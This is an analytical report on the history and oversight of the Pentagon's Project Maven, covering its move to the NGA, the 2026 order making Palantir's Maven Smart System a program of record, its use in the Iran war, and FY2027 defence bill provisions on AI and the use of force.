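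The commission grew partly out of a House bill that Stefanik introduced in March 2018, before the employees' letter became public. Cassano traced it to a bill from Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto. The Armed Services Committee's own bill in May called for a more modest review of advances in AI by the Defense Innovation Board and the under secretary for research and engineering, with a first report after 180 days and a full one within a year. That review, run from inside the Pentagon, would have been less independent than the commission Congress eventually created.

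The commissioners chose Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as chairman and Robert Work, Maven's creator, as vice chairman. Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business, was also a member. Google's withdrawal from Maven had not stopped its executives from advising the government on military AI. The commission was independent of the Pentagon, though its leaders had ties to it. The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the Pentagon to be ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025.

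### The Future of Defense Task Force

The House committee set up its own bipartisan group, the Future of Defense Task Force, in October 2019. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led it. In their September 2020 report, the members called for a national effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to win the AI race.

The task force's most practical proposal was about how the Pentagon buys weapons. It wanted the Pentagon to consider at least one alternative that used AI or autonomy before funding a major programme. It also wanted every new major programme to be ready for AI and able to connect to the military's planned command networks. This would have gone well beyond Maven, which mostly added algorithms to systems the military already had, because officials would have had to consider AI before choosing a system.

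The members also proposed that the United States lead work on a global AI treaty, in the tradition of the Geneva Conventions, to set rules for civilian and military uses. They thought the country could try to win the AI race while negotiating rules for it. Critics of military AI might reply that a government trying to win has little reason to accept limits that would slow it down.

The task force could only make recommendations, and its goals did not determine how much any particular programme should get. Two months before the task force published its recommendations, the House had voted to give Maven $50 million less than the Pentagon wanted.

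## The move to the NGA and the 2026 reorganisation

### Who proposed the transfer

The proposal to break up Project Maven came from the executive branch. At the end of March 2022, the White House sent Congress a fiscal 2023 budget request that gave the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) control of Maven's imagery work. The under secretary of defense for intelligence had run the project until then. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022) reports that Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, the NGA's outgoing director, told a conference in April that his agency would receive the labelled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and "the platform". Other parts of Maven went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's new central office for data and AI. The under secretary's office kept oversight.

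Sharp said the NGA was already applying machine learning to imagery and had worked with Maven since 2017, so the transfer would put two large efforts "under one roof". The agency could also supply imagery specialists to train the models and interpret their output. Mark Munsell, the NGA's chief technology officer, said in Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program* (2022) that the agency was keen to build on the Pentagon's five years of investment.

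These were sensible reasons, although the officials who gave them led the agency that stood to gain. They applied only to imagery, but the Pentagon's plans for Maven also included sound recordings, which an imagery agency had no special claim to handle. This may be why the Pentagon divided the programme.

Defense One suggested that the transfer might also help Maven's findings reach the public sooner, since Sharp wanted to publish more imagery to counter Russian disinformation about Ukraine. But officials said little about Maven after the move. In 2023, Sharp's successor, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, would not give an example of how military units were using it, although he said he was "dying to tell that story", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows*.

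### The delay in Congress

Ronald Moultrie, the under secretary for intelligence, told the April 2022 conference that the Pentagon was working with Congress "to make sure that they are satisfied". Neither he nor Sharp is reported to have said that Congress asked for the transfer. But the Pentagon needed Congress to fund it, and the money was late.

Congress had not passed a full budget when fiscal 2023 began in October 2022. The continuing resolution it passed in September ran until mid-December and did not fund the Maven transfer. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy head, called the resolution "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition".

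The delay was less deliberate than the headline makes it sound. Palmieri complained about a late budget and did not suggest that any member objected to the transfer. Maven had largely avoided the same problem in 2017, but this time the reorganisation counted as new.

Demarest's article also covered the parts of Maven going to the CDAO, so it is weaker evidence of a delay at the NGA. The NGA took operational control of its part in January 2023. Munsell had said the transfer would take place over fiscal 2023, so the agency was still on schedule.

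### The first program of record

The NGA made its part of Maven a program of record on 7 November 2023, although Maven's algorithms were originally meant to feed other programs of record. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reports that this followed nine months of work on requirements and approvals. The agency used the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon procurement rules for frequently updated software.

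That May, Whitworth had said the NGA was "at peace now with this concept" of leading a program of record, which suggests the agency had needed some persuading. He also said Maven had made "some of its most significant technological strides" under the NGA, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA making ‘significant advances’ months into AI-focused Project Maven takeover* (2023). He mentioned better testing and more accurate location of targets but gave no measurements.

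Whitworth was more open about what the software was for. He told DefenseScoop that "all targeting is inherently geospatial" and that the people who choose targets would rely on many of the agency's outputs. The NGA was also training its models on images of destroyed equipment from Ukraine, presumably so they could tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one.

### Two programmes called Maven

NGA Maven finds objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts such detections on a shared map with data from many other sources. It lets users track targets and recommends weapons to use against them.

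Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO and once led Project Maven, publicly demonstrated how this works in March 2026. A user clicks an object on the map to register it as a detection, then moves it into a workflow. The software generates possible courses of action, including the best aircraft or weapon for a strike. The user picks one and can act on it in the same system. Stanley said commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems for this, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

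The two programmes are easy to confuse because they share a name and a history, and because the NGA also administered the Maven Smart System until 2026. In a 2024 press release, Palantir said the NGA's Maven supplied the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the CDAO's work on command and control.

In May 2024, the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. It initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026, every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

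### Feinberg's order of March 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo on 9 March 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Reuters first reported this on 20 March, and The Business Standard carried the report under the title *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

Feinberg ordered that the system's administration, oversight and support move from the NGA to a program office in the CDAO. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a 30-day deadline for moving oversight. The under secretary for research and engineering would replace the NGA as the authorizing official, who decides whether the system and its commercial cloud are secure enough to operate. The Army would manage all the contracts.

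NGA Maven would apparently stay where it was. Katrina Manson, who had just published a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that "in theory" nothing would change there, though she intended to check (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). On 25 March, five days after the Reuters report, the NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, submitted written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee (*National Security Space Programs*, 2026). He still presented NGA Maven as one of his agency's programmes and did not mention Feinberg's order. He said it had more than 30,000 active users and had cut the time needed to detect objects by up to 80% "in some cases". The 80% figure is a best case reported by the commands, and Markham gave no average.

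In 2026, Feinberg moved responsibility for the Palantir system, not all of Maven, from the NGA to the CDAO, and it might not stay there. He also asked for a plan to speed up Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. One option was a separate CJADC2 office, which would become the Palantir system's permanent home.

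Feinberg argued that program-of-record status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability". It would also give the Maven Smart System its own budget line, which Congress should find easier to question or cut, though an established programme usually has more defenders.

Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that the system would be "in as permanent a position as a program can get". She also urged scrutiny of the ties between Palantir's leaders and the Trump administration. Those ties are a fair reason to examine the decision, but she offered no evidence that they had caused it.

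Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, saw a practical case for the change, because the armed services would not organise proper training and maintenance until the Maven Smart System had formal status. But she thought the system had grown so fast because it had "very little structure", and worried that the new status might stifle innovation. She also thought Congress would want more oversight.

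A former senior defence official, who asked not to be named, supported Feinberg's proposals overall but feared that the military would make Palantir's software its main command platform and be locked in "for a decade". The official also worried that the system's role might change from helping staff find targets for human review to letting commanders run strikes from it. Feinberg's order left room for commanders to use it that way.

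The commands that answered DefenseScoop's questions were mostly not worried about the order. Northern Command called it "a positive step", and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. Most of the others declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing security.

### What had moved by December 2026

At least part of the transfer took place. By early August the CDAO had a program director for the Maven Smart System, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. But with eight weeks left before the deadline, a Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, which suggests it had not reached a final decision.

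On 13 November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office kept its existing programmes, including the Maven Smart System, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Eleven days later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon would not say who was directing the Maven Smart System. An unnamed source said Solsbury no longer held the post. The office had also removed most of its leaders' names from its website. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Other sources agreed that Congress, among others, needed to know who was accountable.

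The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the system became a program of record by the September deadline, or that the NGA handed over everything Feinberg listed. The system was under the renamed office by November, but its formal status remained unclear.

### The Iran war and Stanley's testimony

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, made the Maven Smart System much more prominent. In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported that US forces were using the system widely in the war and that it included Claude, an AI model from Anthropic.

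Stanley made the Pentagon's case on 14 May in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The subcommittee's chairman, Don Bacon, and its senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, had both questioned witnesses at the committee's hearings in 2018.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told members that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, which supplies data, had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He said in September that the strikes had taken 38 days, which works out at about 340 a day.

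He also told the subcommittee that the two systems had shortened targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true if he was measuring different steps, but he did not explain the difference. These figures measure speed. He gave none for mistaken detections, civilian casualties or how often people rejected the software's suggestions, so his numbers do not show whether the military was hitting the right targets.

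Stanley's case for the new program of record was also less straightforward than Feinberg's. He told members that traditional programs of record were "built for scale" but "not built for speed", and that the early Project Maven had succeeded by breaking with the usual approach. He still wanted the Maven Smart System to become a program of record so that it could spread across a department with more than three million potential users. His point about speed is close to Probasco's worry, though he evidently thought the system was now mature enough to benefit from the change.

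The former official accepted that the military was using the system but disliked the impression Stanley's public demonstration in March had left. The official told DefenseScoop that viewers had concluded AI was running the war, but "it isn't". The official thought the Pentagon was missing a chance to explain how it used AI responsibly.

The number of Maven users rose with the war. In a statement in May, Stanley put it at over 50,000. On 22 September, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that it had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the growth to the war, but also said that the Pentagon was extending the system to the National Guard Bureau.

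These figures count all users, not just people who choose targets, and many users may have nothing to do with strikes. Stanley said the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Markham's figure of 30,000 users in March was for NGA Maven, so it does not belong to the same series. Stanley also told members about a "four-fold increase in users" without giving a starting date, but if Mazol's figures are right, the increase cannot have begun in January.

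### The fiscal 2027 bill

DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget included more than $1.5 billion to give more of the military access to the Maven Smart System. This was about six times what Congress had authorised for Maven in 2021, and more than the ceiling on Palantir's contract through 2029.

Bacon's subcommittee drafted its part of the defence bill in the same month as Stanley's testimony. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains no provision or instruction that names Maven. The committee sets amounts in the bill's funding tables, so this omission does not show how members view the $1.5 billion.

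Section 1513 would probably cover the Maven Smart System. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Software that recommends a weapon for a strike seems to fit that description. The new policies would have to include requirements for testing, human involvement and later auditing.

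The Pentagon would then report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, listing the systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. As in the 2018 law, Congress would leave the Pentagon to write the rules, but regular reports on individual systems would give members much more information than they had in 2018.

The subcommittee also wanted the military to adopt AI faster. Section 1512 would require the CDAO to create a framework for deploying new models quickly, while section 1501 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Supporters could reasonably say that faster adoption needs better reporting. Critics might reply that the Pentagon could deploy models well before it had finished the new policies on force.

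Members were also concerned about dependence on suppliers, and asked for a report on how the Pentagon could avoid relying on a single cloud provider. The report would have to explain how easily the Pentagon could move data and AI work between clouds, using the War Data Platform and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, as case studies. The Maven Smart System was not among the case studies, although dependence on Palantir was one of the main objections to Feinberg's order.

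The full committee considered about 70 amendments, according to MeriTalk, and approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 around midnight on 4 June. All 12 opponents were Democrats, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). The vote was on a huge bill, so it does not show how members viewed Maven. The committee Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary* still called the bill a continuation of "strong bipartisan work" and welcomed both faster innovation and congressional oversight.

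In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) saw the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of military leaders. Section 1513 fits that reading because it would require the Pentagon to justify its rules on AI and the use of force without cutting any system's funding.

### Suppliers' limits in 2026

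In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier can limit what the military does with its technology, a question Google's employees had raised in 2018. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during the dispute, even though Claude was part of the Maven Smart System. Google, meanwhile, went back to classified military AI work.

Both sides have a serious argument. A company may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and can refuse uses it thinks the model is unsafe for. But if the military builds the model into its command system, a private company's policy can restrict what commanders do in wartime, and voters cannot remove the company's managers.

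The AI provisions in Bacon's subcommittee's part of the bill do not address what limits a supplier may set or what the Pentagon may do to a company that insists on them. Section 1513 would apply whether or not the supplier had its own limits.
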